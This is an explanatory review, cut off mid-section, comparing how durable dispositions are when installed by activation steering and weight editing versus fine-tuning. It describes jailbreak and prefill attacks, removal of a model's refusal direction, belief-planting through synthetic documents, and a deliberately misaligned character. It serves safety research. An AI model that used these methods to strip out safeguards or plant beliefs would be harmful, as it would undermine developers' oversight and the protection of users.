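# Do dispositions installed by steering or editing a language model last as well as trained ones?

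## What are the two ways of installing a disposition, and what would make one robust?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Developers often want to give a model a disposition, which is a stable tendency to behave in a particular way across many prompts, such as declining certain requests or treating some claim as true. They can train the model further on examples of the behaviour, or they can intervene directly by measuring something inside the model and changing its internal state or weights accordingly. Direct intervention usually needs far less data and computing, so it matters whether its effects last as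 well as those of training.

Brevity is a convenient first example because it can be measured by counting words. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, installed it without training in Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. They added instructions such as "The answer should be brief" to a set of requests and recorded how the model's internal state changed. Then they removed the instructions and added the recorded change to the internal state while the model wrote. One prompt requested a film plot with dreams, fist fighting and superpowers, and didn't mention length. The unmodified model wrote 324 words. Adding the change at a weight of 5 shortened the plot to 228 words, a weight of 20 shortened it to 81, and a weight of 40 reduced it to a single sentence of 23 words.

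In *S3-CoT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, to write shorter solutions. The training data were worked solutions, from nearly full length to heavily compressed, to the school maths problems in GSM8K. Training cut the average GSM8K solution from 290 tokens to 183, while accuracy went from 93.3% to 93.2%. The brevity depends on the prompt, because training paired one prompt ("System 1") with compressed reasoning and another ("System 2") with the model's original answers.

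The two results do not rank the methods, since the models and tasks differ and neither figure shows whether the brevity would last.

### From activations to a steering vector

A model processes text in layers. For each token it holds a list of numbers, the activation, which in Meta's Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries. Each layer reads the list and adds to it in two steps:

m = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = m + MLP(m)

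Here h is the activation entering the layer. Attn, the attention step, brings in information from the other tokens the model has read. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. Both steps only add to the activation, so it is a running sum of everything earlier parts of the network have added. This sum is called the residual stream. What one layer adds stays there for later layers unless something cancels it, and a researcher can add to the stream too.

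The usual recipe for what to write is a difference of means. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, applied it to brevity with prompts that invite long answers, once as they stood and once with the instruction "Give a very brief summary response, without preamble." They recorded activations at the point where the answer begins, averaged each set and subtracted:

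v = (mean h on prompts that elicit the trait) − (mean h on prompts that do not)

The result is a steering vector v for each layer. Dividing v by its length gives a direction d of length 1. The topics of the prompts contribute about equally to both means and mostly cancel in the subtraction, so v keeps whatever differs consistently between the sets. Du and colleagues checked that such a difference exists for reasoning length by comparing the activations from long-reasoning and short-reasoning versions of the same problems. The versions hardly separated in the early layers but did from the middle layers on. There, the differences were nearly parallel across problems, so a single vector can represent them all.

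The recipe captures the difference between two sets of prompts, which is not always the behaviour the researcher intended. Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from instructions to avoid a given word, but adding it made the word more likely, presumably because only the prompts that forbade the word mentioned it. They got the effect they wanted by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

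Choosing the layer and the strength takes trial and error. To install brevity, Glass and colleagues ran a 200-trial automatic search over directions and layer-by-layer strengths. The search rewarded short answers and penalised changes in the model's output probabilities on unrelated, harmless prompts.

### Three operations, and how to write them into the weights

Given a unit direction d, a researcher can do three things to an activation h. The dot product dᵀh, found by multiplying the matching entries of d and h and adding the products, measures how much of the direction the activation already contains.

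- Addition: h + αd. The activation moves a fixed distance α along d.
- Removal: h − d(dᵀh). Whatever the activation contains of d disappears.
- Amplification: h + a·d(dᵀh). Whatever it contains of d grows by the factor 1 + a.

Two numbers are enough to see how they differ. Let d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and take three activations:

| h | dᵀh | Addition, α = 1 | Removal | Amplification, a = 0.5 |
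|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (2.6, 1.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | (2.6, 1.8) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (4.6, −2.2) | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |
| (−2, −1) | −2 | (−1.4, −0.2) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−2.6, −1.8) |

On (2, 1), addition and amplification happen to give the same result. On (4, −3), which has no component along d, addition still shifts the activation toward d, but amplification only multiplies zero and changes nothing, so it cannot create a feature that is absent. On (−2, −1), amplification moves the activation further from d, because it enlarges a component that already points against d.

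Glass and colleagues used amplification to make Llama-3.1-8B's answers briefer. Their edit cut the mean answer from 169.8 to 85.1 tokens, but every test prompt included an instruction to be very brief, which gave the edit something to amplify. The results show that the edit strengthened the model's response to a request for brevity, but we can't tell from them how long its answers would be without one.

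Removal and amplification use the same formula with opposite signs. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) multiplies the projection by a coefficient, and a coefficient of −1 gives removal. Scaling by the projection helps because a biased model shows more bias on some inputs than on others, so a push of constant size would overcorrect some inputs and undercorrect others. Addition can also adapt to the input. For output formats such as JSON, Stolfo and colleagues recalculated α at each token so that the component along d reached its average value on prompts that contained the instruction.

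A researcher can perform any of these operations while the model runs, afresh at every token, and leave the weights as they were. That is inference-time steering, and switching it off restores the original model. Removal and amplification also have a permanent form. A layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying some internal vector z by a weight matrix W, so its contribution is Wz. Removing d from that contribution gives

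Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

and the right-hand side is an ordinary matrix applied to z. The developer can work out W′ = W − ddᵀW once, save it in place of W and ship the model. With a strength a, the general form is W′ = W ± a·ddᵀW, where minus suppresses and plus amplifies. To clear the direction out of the stream altogether, the developer makes the same edit to every matrix that writes to it: the token embedding, and the output matrices of the attention and MLP steps. This is embedded steering.

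A constant addition can't be folded into W. The new matrix would have to satisfy W′z = Wz + αd for every z, but at z = 0 the left side is zero and the right side is αd. The constant has to go into the bias, a fixed vector b that some layers add after the multiplication, giving b′ = b + αd. If the architecture has no bias at that point, the developer must add one. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a steering vector as this kind of change in bias. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) shows more generally that any steering rule of the form Mh + c, a matrix applied to the activation h plus a constant, folds exactly into the layer that produces h, with W becoming MW and b becoming Mb + c. Rules that depend on the activation in a more complicated way have to be applied while the model runs.

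Knowledge editing directly changes a single fact in a model, such as which city a famous tower is in. The editor records activations while the model processes the fact's subject, then uses them to calculate a change to selected weights. The edit is meant to make the model treat the new answer as it treated the old one, in conversation and reasoning as well as in the edited sentence.

### Training on behaviour

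Behavioural training adjusts a model based on its outputs, without anyone deciding which internal features should change. The developer chooses a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the developer wants. An algorithm called gradient descent works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this for thousands of batches of examples.

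Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts, using a loss that falls as the model gives those texts higher probability. To make a model's answers brief, a developer would collect a few thousand questions with short answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Training increases a margin, which measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy from the start of training. A developer who wants brevity can mark the shorter answer as preferred, but DPO otherwise tends to make answers longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes this tendency to the objective itself, and its corrected variant gives answers 10–40% shorter than plain DPO does. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct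 Preference Optimization* (2024) adds to the margin a term proportional to the length of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. When the preferred answer is longer, this term already lowers the loss, so training pushes the model less strongly towards that answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model learns from answers it writes itself rather than from text to copy. A second network, the reward model, learns from people's judgements how to score answers. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce the high-scoring ones.

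LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts which numbers training can change, and it works with any of these losses. It freezes a weight matrix W and minimizes the chosen loss by adjusting an addition ΔW = BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. At rank 8, the setting Du and colleagues used, the addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of almost 17 million.

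Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is meant to instill a belief in a model. The developer has a language model generate many documents, such as news reports and textbook passages, that all take a chosen claim for granted, then trains the target model on them as on any other text. The documents don't need to include examples of the model stating the claim in a chat. The developer expects the model to learn the claim the way it learned its other beliefs.

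### A blurred border

Many methods combine features of both approaches. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers froze a model's weights and used gradient descent to learn a steering vector that would bias it towards a particular animal, using 50 demonstrations of the wanted answers. Such vectors can do most of what fine-tuning does. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained modules that adjust the activations after each block of the network. Their accuracy came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04% as many trained parameters.

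Other methods measure how training changed a model and reuse that measurement. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) concerns the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. Its steering vectors are the average difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its base on identical prompts. *Editing models with task arithmetic* does something similar with weights. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, then adds the difference to a model or subtracts it.

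The two methods also mix in the other direction, since some training works on activations. Adila and colleagues also trained weights and activation modules together, and gained up to 3.8% over either alone when they added a constraint that kept the two from learning the same thing. Glass and colleagues point to safety training that simulates the removal of a model's refusal direction, so that the model learns to refuse without it. Du and colleagues used steering to produce the data for training models to be brief. They steered each model along its own length direction to generate solutions of various lengths, then trained it on those with the right answer.

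The usual labels conflate where a change sits in the model with how it was found. Classifying changes by how they were found is better for the question of durability. A direct intervention derives its change from a measurement of the model's internals, without training on examples of the wanted output. By this definition, a vector learned from 50 demonstrations is a product of behavioural training, even though it acts on activations, and vectors taken from fine-tuned models are hybrids.

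The algebra offers no sharper line. Xu and colleagues put local fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors into one expression, in which each method adds something to the activation:

Δh = m₁·ΔW·h + m₂·Δb

Fine-tuning may use both terms, while LoRA uses only the first and a steering vector only the second. Because the first term depends on the current activation, a trained update can have a large effect on one input and almost none on another, whereas a plain steering vector adds the same shift to every input. In practice, though, a LoRA update can also end up acting much like a constant vector. Amplification and removal are direct interventions, but they belong with the first term.

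### Four tests of robustness

"Robust" covers several properties that need not go together. Four tests separate them, and brevity can illustrate each.

A robust disposition withstands counter-instructions and argument. For example, a model that has been made terse would stay terse when a user tells it to write two thousand words, or argues over several turns that short answers are unhelpful. This test measures only how firm the disposition is, and whether firmness is desirable depends on the case. A user is entitled to a long answer, but a developer who has installed a refusal to help with weapons wants it to withstand pressure.

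A robust disposition should appear in **new situations**, on prompts unlike those used to make the steering vector or train the model. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on school maths, and its average answer to medical questions still fell from 453 tokens to 268.

One test of robustness is how much of a disposition remains after further training. Companies and users routinely fine-tune models for their own purposes, often on data unrelated to the disposition. The test applies directly to trained dispositions and embedded steering, because both are stored in the weights. In inference-time steering, the vector is stored outside the model. A developer who still controls the system can recompute it after fine-tuning, as Glass and colleagues recommend, but one who has released the weights to the public no longer has that control.

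**Apart from the new disposition, the model should work as before.** The other three tests count only if the model passes this one, because a model that answers everything with gibberish also ignores counter-instructions. Both kinds of method can fail it. Du and colleagues saw models collapse into repetition when they steered too many layers or steered too hard. When they trained only on the shortest solutions, the answers got shorter still and accuracy dropped substantially. Glass and colleagues got degenerate output when they amplified brevity at full strength in every layer.

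Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off across methods, using pairs of answers that differ only in the trait, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They measured the model's preference for the trait by the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. They called the sum of the probabilities utility, because it shows how much probability is left for sensible answers of either kind. They then varied the strength of interventions in two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For steering vectors, LoRA and local fine-tuning, preference first rose in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and declined on either side. A report that one method holds more firmly is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the strength used and how much utility was lost at that strength.

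*Steering Under Compression* (2026), which steers the length of a model's reasoning, excludes failed outputs from its length measurement and reports the failure rate separately. Steering towards longer reasoning can produce more failures, and failed outputs tend to be unusually long, so including them would make failed steering look successful.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, propose eight criteria for judging any method of adapting a model. Reliability, generalisation and specificity are close to the tests above, but reversibility conflicts with them. Ostermann and colleagues consider it an advantage that a developer can undo steering at will, but if a developer can easily remove a disposition, somebody else may be able to remove it too.

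### First intuitions

Ostermann and colleagues compare fine-tuning to reshaping the landscape through which a computation runs, and steering to deflecting the computation's path through an unchanged landscape. If this picture is right, trained dispositions should last longer than steered ones. Gradient descent adjusts weights throughout the network, on examples from many contexts, so many parts of the network may support a trained disposition, and a clever prompt might disrupt one of them without affecting the others.

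But training may also change a model only superficially. Stolfo and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, changed the weights very little. If the mechanisms behind the old behaviour are still intact, the right prompt or a little more training could bring that behaviour back. A small change is only weak evidence that they are intact, though, because small changes to weights can have large effects on behaviour. Removing one direction alters each matrix along that direction only, yet in the five models Glass and colleagues studied, edits of this type cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%.

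Steering might make a disposition robust because it bypasses the prompt. A counter-instruction can only act through the model's activations, and steering adds its vector to those same activations at every token, whatever the user has typed. But the disposition might still be fragile, because the vector may only push on the activations from outside, without becoming part of the model's own computation.

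One experiment supports the worry. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a steering vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later layer. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a representation of their own, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the effect vanished unless the subtraction came late in the network, around block 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. Through most of the network, then, the effect depended on the added vector still being there. The experiment used simple word tasks, and a personality trait might behave differently.

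The effect of steering can persist across tokens after the steering stops. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports steering OLMo 3 7B, another open-weight model, towards refusal at only the last token of the prompt. The model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse with no further intervention. A short stretch of steering kept most of the control that continuous steering gave, with less loss of general ability. This is compatible with the subtraction experiment, which follows a vector through the layers, where little happens to it until the late layers, while the refusal experiment follows the effect from one token to the next. A model that has begun with "Sorry" will tend to finish the refusal whether or not anyone is still steering it. Later tokens can also attend to the steered token, so the effect of the steering has not entirely gone. In either case the effect lasts only for that answer,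 because the weights are unchanged and the next conversation starts without it.

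## What does a fair comparison between steering and training require?

Suppose a researcher steers one copy of a model to write short answers, trains another copy to do the same, and then tells both to write two thousand words. If only the trained copy stays brief, training may have produced the firmer disposition, or the trained copy may have learned from more examples or already been terser before the request. To rule out the other explanations, the researcher has to hold five things equal: the data, the strength of the trait before any pressure, the number of values each method can change, the effort spent on tuning, and the damage to the rest of the model.

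Few studies make a fair comparison between steering and training. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and only to a limited extent with fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned models that had steering written into their weights, but did not apply the same fine-tuning to a model with a trained disposition.

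### Five things to hold equal

A fair comparison first requires giving steering and training the same data. If the trained model sees five thousand conversations on every subject, and the steering vector comes from fifty questions about cooking, the trained trait will probably hold up better on questions about law, but because of the data rather than the method. A small dataset can favor steering instead. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of controlling two of Google's Gemma models, with 144 examples for each trait. When they cut the number of examples to as few as 6, difference-of-means steering kept a larger share of its full effect than LoRA did.

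Steering and training can use different information from the same examples. A steering vector computed as a difference of means uses examples with the trait and examples without it. Supervised fine-tuning typically learns only from those with the trait, whereas DPO uses both, so DPO is the closer match for steering.

A difference in starting strength is easier to miss. Suppose the unmodified model writes 300 words, the steered copy 100 and the trained copy 50. A user then asks for more detail, and each copy adds 100 words. The steered copy writes 200 words, keeping half of its 200-word cut, and the trained copy writes 150, keeping 60% of its 250-word cut. The trained copy looks more resistant to the request by both total length and share of the cut kept, although both answers grew by the same amount. The researcher can avoid this by adjusting the steering coefficient until both copies write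 equally short answers on average before the pressure starts. The researcher can also adjust a LoRA-trained copy by multiplying its addition BA by a number above or below 1. Equal averages aren't quite enough, because one copy might write 100 words every time while the other varies between 10 and 190.

The number of adjustable parameters also matters. For a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, a steering vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers per layer, while a rank-128 LoRA adapter on two square matrices of the same layer has about two million. The adapter has far more room to fit the trait to different prompts, so it might do better because of its size. Yang and colleagues' results show how much the number of layers alone can matter. They tested PSR, a steering method that learns a direction and a gate that sets the strength at each token, at a single layer and at all layers. In the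 smaller Gemma model, single-layer PSR raised the trait by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.38 points. All-layer PSR raised the trait by 1.31 points and lowered fluency by only 0.07. A researcher who steered one layer and trained every layer could easily attribute this kind of advantage to training.

Unequal tuning can favour either side. A researcher who tries a dozen learning rates for the adapter but takes the steering layer from an old paper will tend to find that training works better. Yang and colleagues' tuning favoured steering instead. They tried 14 strengths for most steering methods and chose among them using the same prompts they used for scoring, but they ran LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one strength each.

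The last requirement, that both methods damage the model equally, matters most when the test is an instruction that opposes the trait, such as telling a model that has been made brief to "write at length". Even a fluent model may fail to follow that instruction if the method has weakened its instruction-following in general. The study should therefore also test instructions unrelated to the trait, such as a request to answer in French. If the model fails to follow those too, its continued brevity is weak evidence that the trait has lasted.

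### One preference dataset, two methods

An early study came close to this design. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) tried to make Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests it would normally refuse. Meta had already trained the model extensively to refuse such requests. Steering and further training both started from the same pairs of answers to harmful requests, one refusing and one complying.

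The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for refusing and compliant answers at the last token, and it was added at every token in layers 2 to 22. The training method was DPO on two LoRA adapters, with the refusal as the preferred answer. One adapter had the standard rank of 128, and the other had rank 1 to make it as close as possible to a steering vector in lightness. The paper estimates that running the rank-128 adapter takes about 512 times as much compute as adding a vector, and the rank-1 adapter about 32 times as much.

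They also tried to repair steering's side effects with a method called KL-then-steer. It first trains the model on 200,000 chat examples while random steering vectors push on its activations, using the loss

E_v [ D_KL( LLM_v(x) ‖ LLM(x) ) ]

LLM(x) is the original model's distribution over next tokens for prompt x, and LLM_v(x) is the distribution of the model being trained, with vector v added. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. The model learns to counteract steering on ordinary requests, but steering still works on jailbreak prompts because they look different from those requests.

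The researchers tested the result with two attacks. The first was a set of harmful requests, some plain and some wrapped in ten jailbreak formats kept out of training. In the second, the prefill attack, the attacker writes the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The researchers measured general helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

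| Model | Jailbreak set: attacks that succeed | Prefill: attacks that succeed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Steered, strength 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Steered, strength 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer, strength 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| DPO, rank 128 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| DPO, rank 1 | 12.9% | 76% | 6.20 |

The prefill column is the closest to a comparison at equal strength. It rests on only 50 requests, so 74%, 76% and 78% differ by at most two requests and are practically the same. At that level, steering lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.86 points, while the adapters lowered it by 0.33 and 0.10. Stickland and colleagues remark that losing one point can be like halving the compute used for a model's original training. On the jailbreak set, steering alone never reached the adapters' level at any strength tested. KL-then-steer recovered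 half a point of MT-Bench but remained well behind DPO, even though its extra training took about 12 hours, compared with 50 minutes for DPO.

Size doesn't explain the adapters' lead over steering very well, since the rank-1 adapter resisted attacks at least as well as the rank-128 one. But this evidence is limited because the two adapters differed in more than rank. The rank-1 adapter changed every matrix in each layer and used twice the learning rate, while the rank-128 adapter changed only the attention key and value matrices.

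The data weren't fully equal either. Only half of the 768 DPO examples were the harmlessness pairs used to build the steering vector. The other half were ordinary chats that trained the adapters to prefer GPT-4's answer to Llama's own. Those chats may well have protected the adapters' MT-Bench score, particularly with GPT-4 as the judge, and the steering vector had no equivalent data. An adapter trained on the harmlessness pairs alone would have shown how much of the advantage came from the method.

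We also can't tell from the study whether DPO made refusal harder to dislodge or just more frequent, because the jailbreak set mixes plain and disguised requests in one success rate. Both methods reinforced a disposition that Llama-2 already had, which may be easier than installing a new one.

Steering did much better on a second trait, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with whatever answer the user suggests. Stickland and colleagues used 40 examples to build a vector against it. The vector cut the share of questions on which the model picked the user's suggestion from 71% to 41%, while the MT-Bench score fell only from 6.53 to 6.45. They trained no adapter for sycophancy, so the gap between the methods on refusal may not hold for other traits. They concluded that steering is a useful addition to LoRA fine-tuning rather than a replacement for it. Adding a little steering to the rank-1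 adapter lowered jailbreak success further, to 7.7%, and reduced the MT-Bench score by another 0.19 points.

### Prompting, steering and training on one scale

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares many methods on hundreds of traits. Each trait is a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that the model should work into its answers whatever the question. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 answers that contain it, and the model to be steered supplied 72 ordinary answers. The methods included prompting, full fine-tuning, LoRA and several kinds of steering vector, and were tested on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

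A language model then judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether the concept is there (C), whether the answer relates to the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

with O = 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that is full of the Golden Gate Bridge and perfectly fluent, but has nothing to do with the question, gets 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. To set the strength of each steering method, Wu and colleagues picked the best value on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. The judge is only moderately reliable. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, about as well as people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57).

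In AxBench, prompting performed best, fine-tuning came second, and most steering methods did much worse. Some of these methods took their vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature supplies a direction for steering, but these vectors did worse than the difference of means. Among the steering methods, only Wu and colleagues' own ReFT-r1 could compete with fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 learns its vector by gradient descent on example answers, so it counts as behavioural training, and no direct intervention in AxBench could compete with fine-tuning.

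More careful tuning has since changed part of the ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had underrated sparse autoencoders, partly because it used one steering strength for every feature. They tried 20 strengths for each feature and generated 20 answers at each strength. They also chose features differently, by checking which ones became active on Stack Exchange posts with a given topic tag. With both changes, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA but stayed below prompting. This comparison favors the autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching features but took the LoRA score from AxBench, which did not filter its concepts this way. Still, the result shows that a method can rank low because little work went into applying it.

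Newer steering methods have also beaten prompting on AxBench's own measure. In Yang and colleagues' tests, A-PSR, the all-layer version of PSR, had higher concept and overall scores than prompting. A-PSR is trained by gradient descent too, so its success isn't evidence that vectors computed by simple subtraction can do the same. The comparison with prompting may not be fair, because, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, these models were trained to follow instructions, which gives prompting a head start. None of these scores measures durability, because AxBench includes no instructions to drop the concept.

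### Strength without a side-effect score

AxBench checks for only two kinds of damage, irrelevance and bad prose, so it can miss other harm. For the steered Llama-2 in the table above, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.75 cut successful prefill attacks from 86% to 74%, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.05 to 4.67, so the drop in successful attacks may not be a real gain in robustness.

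Yang and colleagues measured the damage much more broadly. Besides relevance and fluency, they tested knowledge, language understanding, maths, strict instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, vulnerability to jailbreaks and refusal of harmless requests. They calculated how far the modified model fell below the unmodified one on each of these eleven measures, as a fraction of the measure's full range, and averaged the results. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. For methods with adjustable strength, they plotted the composite against the strength of the concept over the whole range.

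Concept strength and damage generally rose together, much as Xu and colleagues found with strength and lost utility. On the larger Gemma model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points with a composite loss of 0.12. No steering method at any strength produced a stronger concept than prompting without also doing more damage. This result depends little on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in 99.9% of the draws for the larger model, no competitor beat prompting on both concept strength and damage. The figure was 92% when the weights fell mostly on a few measures.

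Steering methods that learn their interventions generally had a better trade-off than those that compute a direction without optimisation, which indirectly supports training. Comparing steering with training directly would require strength curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning, but the study has only one point for each, and full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 of the 500 concepts.

A further test repeated the instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The figures below are for the smaller Gemma model and show the difference in points, on the 0-to-2 scales, from the unmodified model in the same language. The first number in each pair is for English and the second is for the other four languages.

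| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 46% |

The difference of means kept its full concept score in the new languages, but its damage more than doubled and it lost over half of its overall gain. In English, at the strength that gave it its best overall score, it expressed the concept less than a third as strongly as LoRA did. A durability test that used these settings would therefore start with a large mismatch between the two methods.

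Some damage from steering appears only when someone attacks the model. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They distinguish three kinds of specificity, meaning how well steering leaves everything else unchanged. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity covers closely related behaviour, here refusing requests that really are harmful. Robust specificity covers whether the model keeps that related behaviour when the prompts change, here when jailbreak text is added.

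One study compared five steering methods, each with 256 training examples, and chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones. In the main experiment, every method was also designed to preserve proper refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, difference-of-means steering raised compliance with harmless requests from 84% to 92%. The safety score fell only slightly on plain harmful requests, from 0.97 to 0.93, but it fell from 0.55 to 0.27 when jailbreak text preceded the same kind of request. On each of the other three models, the same method lowered jailbreak safety by 15 or 16 points. General abilities mostly stayed intact.

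Goyal and Daumé found the likely cause in the activations. Jailbreak text moves a harmful request towards the region of harmless requests, and the steering vector pushes activations from that region towards compliance. Their tuning used only plain requests, so it couldn't have caught the problem.

The steering methods installed willingness to help, and jailbreaks push in the same direction. The disposition that weakened was the model's older, trained habit of refusing, so this result is not evidence that steered dispositions are fragile. The study also did not compare steering with training the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning against needless refusals might cause the same loss of safety. Two of the five methods learn their vectors by gradient descent from example answers, and they lost 19 and 23 points of jailbreak safety on Llama-3.1-8B, so optimising the vector on behaviour did not prevent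 the loss.

These results also bear on Ostermann and colleagues' ratings of adaptation methods, which cover eight criteria: reliability, generalisation, specificity, reversibility, compute efficiency, data efficiency, usability and composability (whether several adaptations can work together without interfering). On their reading of the literature, difference-based steering is reliable, specific and needs few resources, with mixed evidence on generalisation. Full fine-tuning is reliable and generalises, but it is resource-intensive and tends to disturb other abilities. They call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive" because the evidence comes from separate published studies rather than a common experiment. The high rating for specificity now looks too generous, given the results under jailbreaks and in other languages. They also recommend changing the weights for persistent, general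 changes and steering for temporary ones. That is sensible advice for inference-time steering, but it leaves open whether steering written into the weights would last as well as training.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Does the study include a disposition trained into the weights, or only several kinds of steering?
- Did both methods learn from the same examples, with nothing extra for one side?
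- Was the trait equally strong in both models before the pressure began, on individual prompts as well as on average?
- Did the two methods change the same layers, with a similar number of adjustable values?
- Did the researchers try as many settings for one method as for the other, on prompts they kept apart from the final test?
- At the strength they tested, how much fluency, ability and ordinary instruction-following did each model lose?
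- Would the winner be the same at a different strength?

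## Does a steered trait hold when the prompt tells the model to drop it?

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open-weight models eleven characters, using either training, steering or a written instruction, and then told every version to stop acting and answer normally. The trained characters held up best on average. The steered characters held up much better than the instructed ones on two of the models but poorly on the third.

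### Eleven characters, three ways to install them

Character training is the stage of training that shapes an assistant's manner and apparent values. Anthropic and OpenAI do it but haven't published the full details, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version. They used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on eleven characters: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (candid and devoted to the good of humanity) and misaligned (giving harmful advice that sounds helpful).

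Each character began as a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. Training had two stages. In the first, distillation, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts in character, with the constitution in its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The small model answered the same prompts without the constitution, and DPO trained it to prefer GLM's answers to its own. The training examples left out the constitution, so the small model learned to produce the character without being told to in the prompt.

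In the second stage, introspection, the distilled model wrote its own training data. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten prompts asking it to describe itself, for example in a biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself. Pairs of copies also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations. Maiya and colleagues then ran SFT on these 12,000 texts, hoping to teach the model details of the character that the constitution doesn't mention. For example, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Both stages trained rank-64 LoRA adapters, on about 6 million tokens for distillation and 8 million for introspection.

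Maiya and colleagues gave the written instruction by putting the constitution in the small model's system prompt, using the template GLM had received. To build the steering vector, they repeatedly asked the model to talk about anything, with and without that system prompt, and recorded how the activations differed. They used the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which the differences vary most, rather than their average. They added this vector at every layer from one eighth to seven eighths of the way through the network.

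### Telling the model to stop

The test used 500 prompts from a dataset not used in training. Every version of every model answered each prompt once unchanged and eight more times, each with a different counter-instruction at the end. Some counter-instructions told the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. Others asked for a neutral tone or the style of an ordinary helpful assistant.

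A classifier then had to name the character behind each answer. Maiya and colleagues made one for each model by fine-tuning a small language model on the answers without counter-instructions. If a counter-instruction works, the model goes back to sounding like a standard assistant and the classifier has little to go on. The measure was F1, which combines two shares. Recall is the share of the sarcastic model's answers that the classifier labels sarcastic, and precision is the share of answers labelled sarcastic that really came from the sarcastic model:

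F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

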